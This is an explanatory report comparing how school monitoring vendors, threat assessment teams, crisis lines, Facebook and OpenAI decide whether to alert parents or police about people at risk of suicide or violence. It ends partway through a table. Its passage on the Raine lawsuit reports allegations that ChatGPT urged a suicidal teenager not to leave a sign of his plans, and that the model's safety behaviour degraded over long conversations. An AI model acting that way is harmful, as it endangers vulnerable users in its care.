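Vendors defend their products with counts of students saved. Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 students who were attempting or planning suicide in the 2020–21 school year. GoGuardian (2025), which sells a rival product called Beacon, estimated that it had "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. According to a footnote, that is the number of at-risk students Beacon had alerted schools about. Both companies are counting students they flagged, most of whom would probably have survived anyway.

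GoGuardian also cites the Neosho district in Missouri, which once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average and reported no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon. Neosho introduced community programmes at the same time. In a small district, a few deaths can produce an extreme rate, and a few years without any may follow by chance.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* is the best comparison available. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 other counties, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the two groups' rates changed over time. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, after adjusting for demographic and regional differences. GoGuardian wrote "We analyzed" in its announcement of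 the result, which suggests that the company did the work itself.

The preprint acknowledges that it can support only limited conclusions about cause. Counties that buy monitoring software may also hire more counsellors, and nobody assigned the software to counties at random. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because county rates include young people whom Beacon never monitored. To lower the whole county's rate by a quarter, the software would have to prevent more than a quarter of deaths among those it did monitor. According to Newsday's account, the investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* found no independent study showing that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

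What alerts achieve also depends on who is there to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, co-author of a 2023 report on the subject for the research organisation RAND, told the investigation that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors. There are also harms to weigh against any benefit. The Vancouver records potentially outed at least six LGBTQ+ pupils to school officials. Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle after a pilot in which, according to an advocate, a self-harm alert led to a pupil being outed to their family.

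The evidence on how to rank pupils by risk is firmer. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) used data from Bark, another monitoring company, which employed several of the researchers. The study identified 227 pupils who had set off a severe alert, meaning a statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. It matched each with five pupils at the same school who had been about as active online, and compared what all of them had written earlier. The software had sorted the earlier warning signs into eight types, such as depression, bullying and violence. Pupils with five or more types had about 79 times the odds of a later severe alert compared with pupils with none (confidence interval 34 to 180).

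No single type came near that figure, so several different signs together deserve more weight than one alarming phrase. But the outcome measured was another alert from the same software. Reviewers confirmed the alerts were valid, but nobody checked them against hospital records, and the pattern may partly reflect that some children write more openly than others.

### The five steps of a threat assessment

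Threat assessment is a structured judgement by trained people about whether someone who has alarmed others is likely to attack. The US Secret Service developed it to protect public officials. After a series of school shootings in the 1990s, the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia adapted it for schools as what are now the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Their central distinction is between a transient threat, which reflects no real intent to harm, and a substantive threat, which poses a continuing risk to others. Cornell (2020), in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines*, sets out five steps:

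1. The school's team interviews the pupil, the intended victim and witnesses, and writes down exactly what the pupil said. If nothing suggests an intent to harm, the case ends.
2. The team tries to resolve the threat as transient. A joke or an angry outburst qualifies if the pupil retracts it or gives a convincing explanation or apology. If the team is unsure, it treats the threat as substantive.
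3. For a substantive threat, the team takes precautions, warns the intended victim and contacts the parents on both sides. A threat to hit or fight someone counts as "serious", and the case normally ends here.
4. A threat to kill, rape or cause very serious injury with a weapon counts as "very serious". The pupil gets a mental health screening, and the police look for evidence of planning and preparation. The school may suspend the pupil for a few days meanwhile.
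5. The team puts a safety plan into effect, stays in contact with the pupil and revises the plan if it isn't working.

Under this procedure, the Tennessee girl's case would probably have ended at the second step, after a conversation with her and her friends. The boy who wrote about bringing a gun to school would have been more likely to reach the fourth step, where the police become involved anyway. Under the Guidelines, the school establishes what the pupil said and why before it involves the police, unless the danger is clearly immediate. The Guidelines also direct the team to look for evidence that software can't detect from the text, such as a knife in a backpack or a pupil's refusal to settle a dispute after a fight.

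Schools that use threat assessment tend to punish pupils less. In a trial of 40 schools, researchers trained half the schools immediately and the other half a year later. Among the 201 pupils who made threats during that year, those in the trained schools were about four times as likely to receive counselling, a third as likely to get a long suspension and an eighth as likely to have to change schools. The trial measured how schools responded to threats, so it is not evidence that violence fell.

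*BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of behavioural threat assessment and management, reports that police took action in only 1% of cases in one large study and 1.8% in another. Suspension was much more common, at 43% of cases in a Virginia study and 26% in a Florida one. A survey of 121 California high schools found that greater use of threat assessment did not lower suspension rates.

Much of the evidence comes from people with ties to the method. In *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (2025), Cornell discloses a financial interest in the Guidelines. A review cited in *Holding collaboration together* found that 18 of 23 articles on school threat assessment were about some version of his model.

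### How many threats pupils carried out

The largest study, *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026), which Cornell co-wrote, covers 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. Pupils went on to attack in 1,533 of them, or 10.9%, and 38 cases involved a serious injury. Another large study, covering 166 schools in five states, found attempted violence in about 10% of cases. Two smaller studies found 2.5% and 17%. Daviess gives the rates for each kind of threat in the two large studies:

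| Team's classification | Attempted, five-state study | Attempted, Florida study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very serious substantive | 29.2% | 30.2% |
| Serious substantive | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Transient | 8.0% | 7.0% |

The teams' judgements are clearly informative, since pupils attempted to carry out substantive threats roughly three to five times as often as transient ones. Threats are graded "very serious" by how bad the threatened harm would be, and in Florida these threats were no more likely to lead to an attack than threats to hit somebody. Most of the violence was minor. In the five-state study, 234 pupils attempted an attack, and 57 of these attempts were averted. Of the 177 that went ahead, 102 caused no injury and seven caused a serious one. The figures therefore apply much more to school fights than to shootings, which are too rare for such a study to measure.

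Teams also warned the victims and supervised the pupils who had made substantive threats, which presumably stopped some attacks and lowered the rates. An AI company would have the same trouble measuring the precision of its referrals, because when a referral prevents an attack, the company can't confirm that the user would have carried it out.

Pupils whose threats are labelled transient can account for many of the attacks, because most threats are transient and even a low rate adds up. If a district handled 80 transient threats and 20 substantive ones, about six attacks would follow from each group at the Florida rates, so half the attackers would be pupils the teams had thought harmless. Teams also disagree about the labels. In a study of 844 cases, raters agreed 70% of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive, about the same rate as among the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's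 replies for OpenAI. In 2013 a Colorado high school pupil whose school had assessed him as a low-level risk killed another pupil and himself. The school had left available information out of the assessment and had not properly followed up its safety plan.

### Making a threat, posing a threat, and leakage

Threat assessment is meant to determine whether someone is moving towards violence, and a threatening sentence is only one reason to start an assessment. Some people who make threats pose no danger, as was apparently true of the boy in Arizona who deleted his joke. Others prepare for violence, for example by getting a weapon and studying a building, without saying anything to the intended victims. Software that detects threatening sentences finds people who make threats, and investigators then have to determine which of them are dangerous.

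Studies by the FBI and the Secret Service found that school attackers had often been bullied and become angry and depressed, but so many other pupils fit this description that both agencies warned schools against profiling. A more useful warning sign was that almost all the attackers had communicated their intentions beforehand, usually to their peers. Threat assessors call this leakage. Cornell cites several studies of planned shootings that authorities prevented because a pupil reported what they had heard.

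Leakage is a much better guide to where to look than to whom to refer. Nearly every attacker leaked, but that doesn't mean many of the people who say such things will attack, as the Florida figures for transient threats show. The value of leakage also depends on someone reporting it to people who can investigate. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* found that most of the German schools it studied had no specific guidelines for handling such cases and brought in psychologists or other experts relatively late. When a user confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, the company may be the only one able to report it.

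*Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, a Finnish study, used a published set of questions to judge such threats. The questions cover, among other things, whether the young person approves of violence, is capable of carrying out the threat, has begun to prepare and intends to act. A reviewer with a long chat history may be able to answer the questions about attitude and preparation, and sometimes the one about intent, but capability is usually much harder to judge from text.

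## Crisis lines and emergency dispatch without consent

Crisis lines have decided for decades when to send help to someone who has not agreed to it, a practice they used to call "active rescue". They have published their rules and some of their figures. Unlike a company's reviewer, a crisis counsellor can ask someone whether they intend to act and have the means.

The main US crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can phone, text or message online. SAMHSA, a federal health agency, oversees and helps to fund it. The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network, and more than 200 independent local centres answer the calls and messages. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), 988 received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026.

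### The rules that 988 counsellors follow

Counsellors ask everyone two questions, usually within about the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat. The first is whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today. The second is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors may change the wording if they still get the same information. A yes to the first question leads to a full safety assessment. If the person answers yes to the second, the counsellor must find out whether an attempt is in progress, because it may not be safe to go on talking.

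The assessment covers desire, intent, capability and "buffers". Hopelessness and psychological pain are signs of desire, and a stated plan or preparations are signs of intent. Capability includes access to means, past attempts and intoxication. Buffers are things that may hold the person back, such as reasons for living, plans for the future or a friend nearby.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (988's former name), explain how suicidal desire, intent, capability and buffers against suicide combine. Desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk by itself. If the caller also has both intent and capability, buffers may make no difference, but if the caller has only one of those, buffers may be decisive. The model is meant to inform the counsellor's judgement and does not produce a score. When Gould and colleagues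 wrote, nobody had tested how well it predicts imminent attempts, and Vibrant's research director still knew of no such test in a 2024 review.

The rules on dispatch are in 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which took effect in December 2022. Vibrant last revised it in June 2024. The next review was due in May 2026, but the 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still lists the 2024 version. The rules apply if an attempt is in progress or the person is at imminent risk, meaning that without action they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future". The counsellor must then:

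1. Engage the person in securing their own safety.
2. Work with them on the least invasive intervention that can keep them safe. They might agree to stay with a relative, for example, or to see a mobile crisis team.
3. Start an involuntary intervention "only as a last resort", if the person still "remains unwilling and/or unable to take action to secure their own safety" or an attempt is already in progress.

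At the third step, the policy requires the counsellor to request dispatch "with or without the caller/chatter/texter's consent". The US emergency exception permits a company to disclose a chat but does not require it to.

Every centre must have a supervisor available during all its opening hours. Ideally, counsellors get the supervisor's approval before requesting a dispatch, though each centre writes its own rule. According to the companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, an experienced colleague cannot substitute for the supervisor. After every dispatch, including those the caller agreed to, a supervisor reviews the decision with the staff involved, ideally within 72 hours. They record whether the person was at imminent risk, whether the counsellor sought consent and whether any less invasive option remained.

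The centre must also confirm that the responders reached the person. The counsellor can stay on the line until they arrive, or phone the 911 centre, the hospital or the person afterwards. If the responders found nobody, the counsellor can try a friend or relative, or ask the police to keep checking. Many centres make follow-up calls in the days after a crisis. These calls matter even when someone has gone to hospital, since suicide risk peaks about a week after discharge from inpatient care.

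### How often they send help without consent

Gould and colleagues asked counsellors at eight centres to fill in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. Between February and September 2012, 132 counsellors reported 491 such calls. They sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of the calls and with it on 19.1%. On another 39.1% (192 calls), they judged by the end that the risk had fallen enough to make a dispatch unnecessary. If they had sent help at the start of every call, they would have sent it on those 192 calls too. The researchers collected no identifying details, so they couldn't check what happened to the callers later.

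Talking helped much less once an attempt had begun. Counsellors reduced the risk enough on 10 of the 99 calls with an attempt in progress, compared with 48% of calls without one. This supports the order of the steps. Half an hour of conversation does little harm while someone is still only thinking about suicide, but after an attempt has begun, a delay of minutes may mean an ambulance arrives too late to help.

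Counsellors intervened without consent on 18% of calls in which the caller engaged well with them and 54% of calls in which the caller did not. Good rapport may have made callers safer, or callers in less danger may have found it easier to talk. Volunteers intervened without consent on 43% of calls and paid staff on 24%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between centres, though volunteers may have had harder calls.

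*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a review by Vibrant's research director, gives the most detailed recent figures for the network. Centres that reported data for fiscal years 2020 to 2023 sent emergency services for 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. The caller had agreed in 16,779 cases and had not in 16,402. In the remaining 5,578, responders could not find the person. Dispatch without consent therefore followed at least 0.8% of calls, close to the 1% reported in CBS News' *Will 988 call the police*. The review's figures exclude texts and chats.

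The table shows the rates by type of call. The last row covers calls from a third party, such as a friend or relative, about someone else.

| Calls | Emergency services sent with consent | Sent without consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent risk, 2012 (Gould and colleagues) | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| Attempt in progress, 2012 (Gould and colleagues) | 30.3% | 47.5% |
| Imminent risk, fiscal years 2020–23 (Drapeau) | 25.3% | 24.8% |
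| Imminent risk reported by a third party, April–September 2021 (Drapeau) | 16.0% | 28.3% |

The 0.8% and the 25% describe the same practice. Counsellors judged callers to be at imminent risk in about 3.4% of all calls, and dispatches without consent equal about a quarter of that number. The match is approximate because centres count dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately. Even allowing for unanswered calls, a rate of 0.8% across the 15.8 million calls to 988 since its launch would mean more than 100,000 dispatches without consent.

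Dispatch rates vary widely between centres. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. This may be partly because counsellors disagree about what "imminent" means. Drapeau acknowledges that the Lifeline's definition may be too imprecise, and quotes an earlier writer's warning that the word "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". The reported average may also be unrepresentative, because the number of local centres supplying data fell from 92 to 20 over the period.

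### Finding the caller and answering in time

About one in seven dispatches from the reporting centres failed to find the person. Technology has helped a little since then. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the network's switch in September 2024 to routing calls by the phone's approximate location. Calls previously went by area code, so a caller who had moved house could reach a centre a thousand miles away. An approximate location is enough to choose a centre, but responders need an address. Texts still go by area code, and the largest phone companies have until April 2027 to send location data with them. Chats go by the zip code the user types in.

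The monthly average wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds from July 2022 to September 2025. For texts, it ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, and for chats from 27 seconds to more than four minutes. Text waits rose in June and July 2024, when volume surged. To limit delays, the network passes unanswered calls to a national backup centre after about two minutes, and texts and chats after five. SAMHSA's main measures of capacity end when a counsellor answers, so they do not show how long an ambulance or police car then takes to arrive.

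### Crisis Text Line's queue

Crisis Text Line, a non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text, uses software to decide whom to answer first. When the service began in 2013, it moved a conversation to the front of the queue if the first few messages contained any of 50 words, such as "suicide". According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, this moved people to the front who wrote that they were not suicidal, but missed some who described what they were about to do without using any of those words.

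Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a model trained on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses than the list. Crisis Text Line also reports that the model is 90.2% accurate, but this figure is as uninformative as Supportiv's similar agreement rate.

According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, by December 2017 a newer model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. The organisation could then answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. In the two days after the 2016 election, when four times as many people as usual texted, high-risk texters waited an average of 39 seconds, according to an interview in Caring Magazine. All these numbers are the organisation's own and nearly a decade old.

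An invented example shows why sorting helps even when the model makes many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people are waiting and 50 of them are at high risk. The model catches 43 of the 50 (86%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). Counsellors who answer these 138 people first will reach the 43 after working through less than a seventh of the queue. The seven high-risk texters the model missed may wait longer, because up to 138 people who arrived after them could be answered first.

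When a crisis line wrongly flags a texter as urgent, that person gets an answer sooner and others wait a little longer. Because the harm is so small, a crisis line can move someone to the front of the queue on weak evidence, and an AI company can do the same when deciding which chats its reviewers read first.

The queue also raised privacy concerns, because Crisis Text Line built its model from 65 million stored messages. In 2022 Politico reported that it was also giving conversation data to Loris.ai, a for-profit spin-off that makes customer-service software and in which it held a stake. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who called the arrangement "a real ethical line for a nonprofit to cross". Crisis Text Line answered that it had always been open about Loris and shared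 no personally identifiable information. The privacy group EPIC objected to the commercial use even if the data was thoroughly anonymized. Within days, according to Silicon Republic, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

Removing names reduces the chance of exposing someone, but it doesn't give them a say in how their crisis messages are used. An AI company that stores flagged chats to improve its detector will face the same temptation to use them for other products.

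### The case against sending police

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for trans people, does not involve police or emergency services without a caller's explicit consent. Its 2024 publication *The Problem With 988* draws on the experiences of people who have sought help and calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the 988 policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but was "not that different" in practice.

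Before 988 launched, the Bazelon Center, a disability-rights group, warned in *A New Day or More of the Same* (2022) that Lifeline calls "often" led to a police visit followed by jail or involuntary hospitalisation. This is wrong for calls overall, but "often" is fair for callers whom counsellors judge to be at imminent risk, about one in four of whom have emergency services sent without their consent.

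The figures on deaths are alarming, but they don't show how risky a welfare check is. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data from December 2022 in which 21% of deaths involving police were of people with a mental illness or substance use disorder, and compares this with the at most 5% of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness. The first group is defined much more broadly than the second, so the comparison exaggerates how overrepresented people with mental illness are among the deaths. The deaths also come from every kind of police encounter, and estimating the risk of a single welfare check would require knowing how many checks end safely. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites several studies of arrests, injuries and shootings after police responded to mental health crises. These make the danger credible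 but don't show how large it is.

The Lifeline accepts part of the argument about trauma. Gould and colleagues report that its earlier policy made involuntary intervention a last resort because such intervention can be needlessly stigmatising and traumatic and may deter people from seeking help again. In a 2023 Pew poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to hospital against their will and 23% that they might end up in jail.

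People who worry about police may still seek help, so measuring deterrence would require following people after an unwanted visit to see whether they sought help the next time. Professionals do report avoiding the police. In one study cited in *Opening the Door Wider*, most of the Chicago social service providers interviewed said they would call 911 only as a last resort.

Fear of dispatch could matter even if it deters only a small share of callers. Of every 1,000 people who call 988, about 34 are at imminent risk and eight get a dispatch without consent. Suppose that fear keeps away one would-be caller in 20, and that these people are as likely as the others to be at imminent risk. Then for every eight dispatches without consent, about two people at imminent risk never call. The one-in-20 figure is only an assumption, and the true share could be close to zero or several times higher. Those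 who stay away may also be at greater risk than those who call, for example because they have already had a bad encounter with police.

### Replies, and mobile crisis teams

The Lifeline argues that some people will die without dispatch. The 988 Lifeline (2024) expects counsellors to call 911 or the police only when harm is imminent or in progress and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. In a study that monitored calls in 2003 and 2004, counsellors sent emergency services in only six of 33 suicide attempts in progress. Eight of the other callers changed their minds, but in the remaining 19 cases the researchers saw nothing that reduced the danger. These findings led to the first Lifeline policy on imminent risk. The eight changes of mind also suggest that a person who refuses help during a crisis may feel differently an hour later.

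Another reply is to accept the criticism of police and send someone else. Mobile crisis teams are mental health workers who go to the person, often without a police officer. The Lifeline requires its centres to find out which alternatives exist locally and to seek a formal agreement with any mobile team in their area. In the 2012 calls, counsellors either rarely had this option or rarely used it. They arranged a mobile team with the caller's agreement on 22 of the 491 calls and without it on five. They sent emergency services on 213.

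Mobile teams are becoming more common. KFF reports that by 2024 they were available throughout 34 states and handling 40% more cases than in 2022. Some of the federal money behind this growth runs out in 2027. Even where a team exists, a counsellor may be unable to send it. According to *From Patchwork to Precision*, a post by the crisis-service provider Behavioral Health Link, 988 centres can dispatch mobile teams in only 27 states. The growth figures measure use, so they do not show that people visited by a mobile team fare better than people visited by police.

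Mobile teams also answer only part of the objection. A centre can send a team to someone who has refused one, and the policy has a rule for confirming that such visits took place. A team also cannot replace an ambulance when someone needs urgent medical treatment. SAMHSA's *988 & 911* (2025) keeps a role for 911 and local police where harm is imminent and the person needs medical help.

One study cited by KFF found that suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower after 988 launched than they would otherwise have been. The study evaluated the whole service, which mostly consists of conversations, so it can't show whether the few dispatches made without consent saved lives.

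### What an AI company lacks

The 988 Lifeline lets counsellors ask everyone about suicide directly. Its reason is that people who contact it have chosen a suicide prevention service, which doesn't always apply to chatbot users, who may have come for help with homework.

The first two steps of the protocol also need a live conversation, and a company's reviewer usually reads the chat after it has ended. A company that refers someone based only on the text is in roughly the position of a counsellor at the start of a call, before the conversation that made dispatch unnecessary on 39% of imminent-risk calls. The chatbot can do some of this work by helping the user make a safety plan and offering to connect them with a counsellor, and the company can bring in a trained person before anyone considers the police. It is unclear whether talking to a chatbot lowers risk the way rapport with a counsellor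 appears to.

When an AI company reports a user to the police, its position is closest to that of a third party who calls a crisis line about someone else. The counsellor asks how the caller knows the person at risk and how to reach that person, and tries to set up a three-way call. The caller may agree to stay with the person or take them to hospital. An AI company can give the police the user's words, but it can't stay with the user and often has no phone number to offer. Even with the caller's help, these calls end in dispatch without consent more often than with it. Drapeau cites a study of 172 such calls in which emergency services were more likely to become involved when it was uncertain whether an attempt was in progress. A company reading a chat log is nearly always uncertain about this, so it would probably seek dispatch more readily than a counsellor unless its rules prevented it.

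Finding the user is also harder for an AI company than for a crisis line. Counsellors can ask for an address, yet responders still failed to find about one person in seven. A company working from an IP address or an old billing record may send officers to the wrong house, alarming a stranger and leaving the user without help.

Finally, a crisis centre learns from its dispatches. It must seek a formal agreement with the nearest 911 centre, which it can phone afterwards to ask whether responders found the person. A company with users in thousands of police districts cannot realistically make such an agreement with each one. Unless the police report back, its reviewers won't find out whether the user was in danger or the visit made things worse, and they may repeat their mistakes. These gaps strengthen the case for referring suicidal users to a crisis line instead of the police, as OpenAI chose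 to do in 2025.

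## Self-harm: Facebook's calls to first responders and OpenAI's decision against them

Crisis lines send help to people who have refused it, but only as a last resort and usually after talking with them. Since 2017 Facebook has asked police and other local responders to check on users who seem about to harm themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2025 that it was not reporting such users to the police, although it might report users who planned to harm others.

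### How Facebook finds users at risk

Facebook users could already report a friend's post that sounded suicidal, and in 2017 the company added software that looks for such posts. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes classifiers that score the text of a post and the comments under it. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under posts that reviewers had judged urgent, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. Another model combines these scores with the hour and the day of the week, since experts regard the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts.

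At first the software flagged too many harmless posts to be useful, because people often write "kill" or "die" without meaning it. Facebook's engineers fixed this by changing the harmless examples in the training data from ordinary posts to ones that a worried user had reported and a trained reviewer had cleared, such as jokes about having too much homework. These were much more useful for training the software to distinguish harmless posts from real risks. An AI company's reviewers produce the same kind of examples whenever they dismiss a flag. But if they dismiss a real case, a detector trained on that decision may miss others like it.

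The software also decides which reports reviewers see first. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017) writes that the reports it marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others, but does not say how long either kind took. A trained reviewer then reads the post and can show the user helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may call local responders. It has automated the search for their contact details, and Fortune (2017) reports that the company tries to have specialists who can call in the local language available at any hour.

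AI companies would need the same arrangements to report suicidal users, but they would have less information. Facebook can see from comments how a user's friends interpret a post, and it usually has the user's real name, while ChatGPT conversations have no comments and a free account may have no name.

### Thousands of calls and no published outcomes

In the month before Facebook's November 2017 announcement, responders made more than 100 welfare checks after the company's software detected a risk. Card counted more than 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, gave a first-year total of 3,500 reports (MPR News, *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018).

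These counts are hard to reconcile. If they measured the same thing, Facebook would have made about 2,500 calls in two months after making about 1,000 in the previous ten months. Card's figure covers only checks that the software prompted, so the larger total may include posts that users reported. Davis nevertheless cited the larger total as evidence that the technology was working well.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help". The number of calls can't show how many of them were in danger, how many the responders found, or what happened to them afterwards. In 2019 the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised Facebook for not publishing outcomes. A New York Times review of four police reports, summarised by Advisory Board (2019), suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, but four reports are too few to estimate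 an error rate.

Facebook could have collected some of this information by phoning responders after a sample of the checks to ask whether they had found the person and whether an attempt was under way. Crisis centres already make such calls after a dispatch. Facebook was contacting responders about ten times a day (3,500 calls a year) and had thousands of people reviewing content.

Facebook excluded the European Union from the programme from the start, and still did at the end of 2018, because data protection law there restricts the collection of personal health details. A computer's estimate that a named person is suicidal is arguably health information, even if the estimate is wrong. The same restriction could apply to an AI company that scores its users' chats for suicide risk.

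Meta, formerly Facebook, still alerts emergency services when its reviewers believe that harm is imminent. Its *Suicide prevention* page describes automated detection in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram, and states that the resulting checks have saved lives. Some of them probably have. People who post or broadcast have an audience, and some of them hope that someone will respond. A private conversation with a chatbot, including Meta's own, has no audience that could raise the alarm.

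### OpenAI's privacy argument

OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It relied instead on ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The word "currently" in OpenAI's statement left room for a change.

Three weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, developed the argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He compares a chat with a conversation with a doctor or lawyer and wants the law to protect it in the same way. He makes exceptions for the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, which automated systems would look for and could pass to human reviewers.

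The comparison with doctors supports a weaker rule than the one OpenAI adopted, because medical confidentiality has exceptions. In many places, a doctor who believes that a patient is about to attempt suicide may tell others or have the patient detained.

### What the Raine complaint alleges

On the day OpenAI published its statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

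The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the original filing argued that OpenAI could have sent the messages to human reviewers but chose not to for conversations about self-harm.

False alarms on unrelated messages could hardly explain 377 flags. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, a user would have to send about 377,000 harmless messages to collect that many. At 650 messages a day, the highest rate in the complaint, that would take about 19 months, and Adam had used ChatGPT regularly for about seven. A novelist writing about suicide could still collect hundreds of flags, because the software would make the same mistake repeatedly. The number of flags was therefore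 a good reason for a person to read the conversations, but not enough to justify calling anyone. If the complaint quotes the chats fairly, a reader would have needed only a few minutes to see that Adam was not writing fiction.

Even if OpenAI had reviewed only messages scored 90% or higher, 23 messages would have reached a reviewer. According to the complaint, the detector worked well enough over those months, but nobody was assigned to act on what it found. It was much less reliable at the end, when it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last image Adam uploaded, which the complaint presents as plain evidence of what he was about to do. Waiting for one unmistakable signal is therefore risky, because the detector may miss it.

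OpenAI's choice to rely on the chatbot also assumes that the chatbot keeps giving good advice. According to OpenAI's own test results, cited in the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% in longer dialogues. OpenAI acknowledged in its August statement that parts of the model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first and break its own rules many messages later. A chatbot's advice is therefore least dependable for people who spend months discussing suicide with it.

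The complaint quotes Adam as writing that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT as urging him not to leave it out. His parents learned about the conversations only after his death.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the lawsuit

OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy and denied responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

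Both sides' numbers may be correct. If so, ChatGPT gave much the same advice more than 100 times to a boy whose messages were becoming more alarming. A human counsellor would probably have tried something else long before then. The repeated advice is evidence that OpenAI did not ignore the danger, but it also suggests that a helpline referral was not enough in this case. The company's point about the ignored cries for help is a fair warning that telling a family may not be enough either.

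Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge ordered 13 cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated in January 2026. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

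State governments are making similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight more state attorneys general in October, whose allegations include failing to discourage suicide. Much of this litigation concerns how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and what it told the public about safety, so even a verdict for the Raines might not settle when a company has to alert someone.

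### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In September 2025 OpenAI began to move away from its August position, starting with children. In an interview reported in ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about suicidal minors whose parents the company could not reach. He then wrote in an article that, for suicidal users under 18, OpenAI would try to reach the parents first, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

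When OpenAI launched alerts to parents on 29 September, it was still working out how and when to involve the police or other emergency services. Its April 2026 post on community safety mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. So OpenAI has said it intends to make the exception for minors, but it has not published a procedure or a count of cases.

Adults later got a similar option. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced in February a coming "trusted contact" feature, which the company began to release on 7 May. The two schemes work as follows, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The time for parental alerts comes from MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*.

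| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the alert | A parent with a linked account | One adult whom the user has nominated and who has accepted |
| Who decides to send it | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag |
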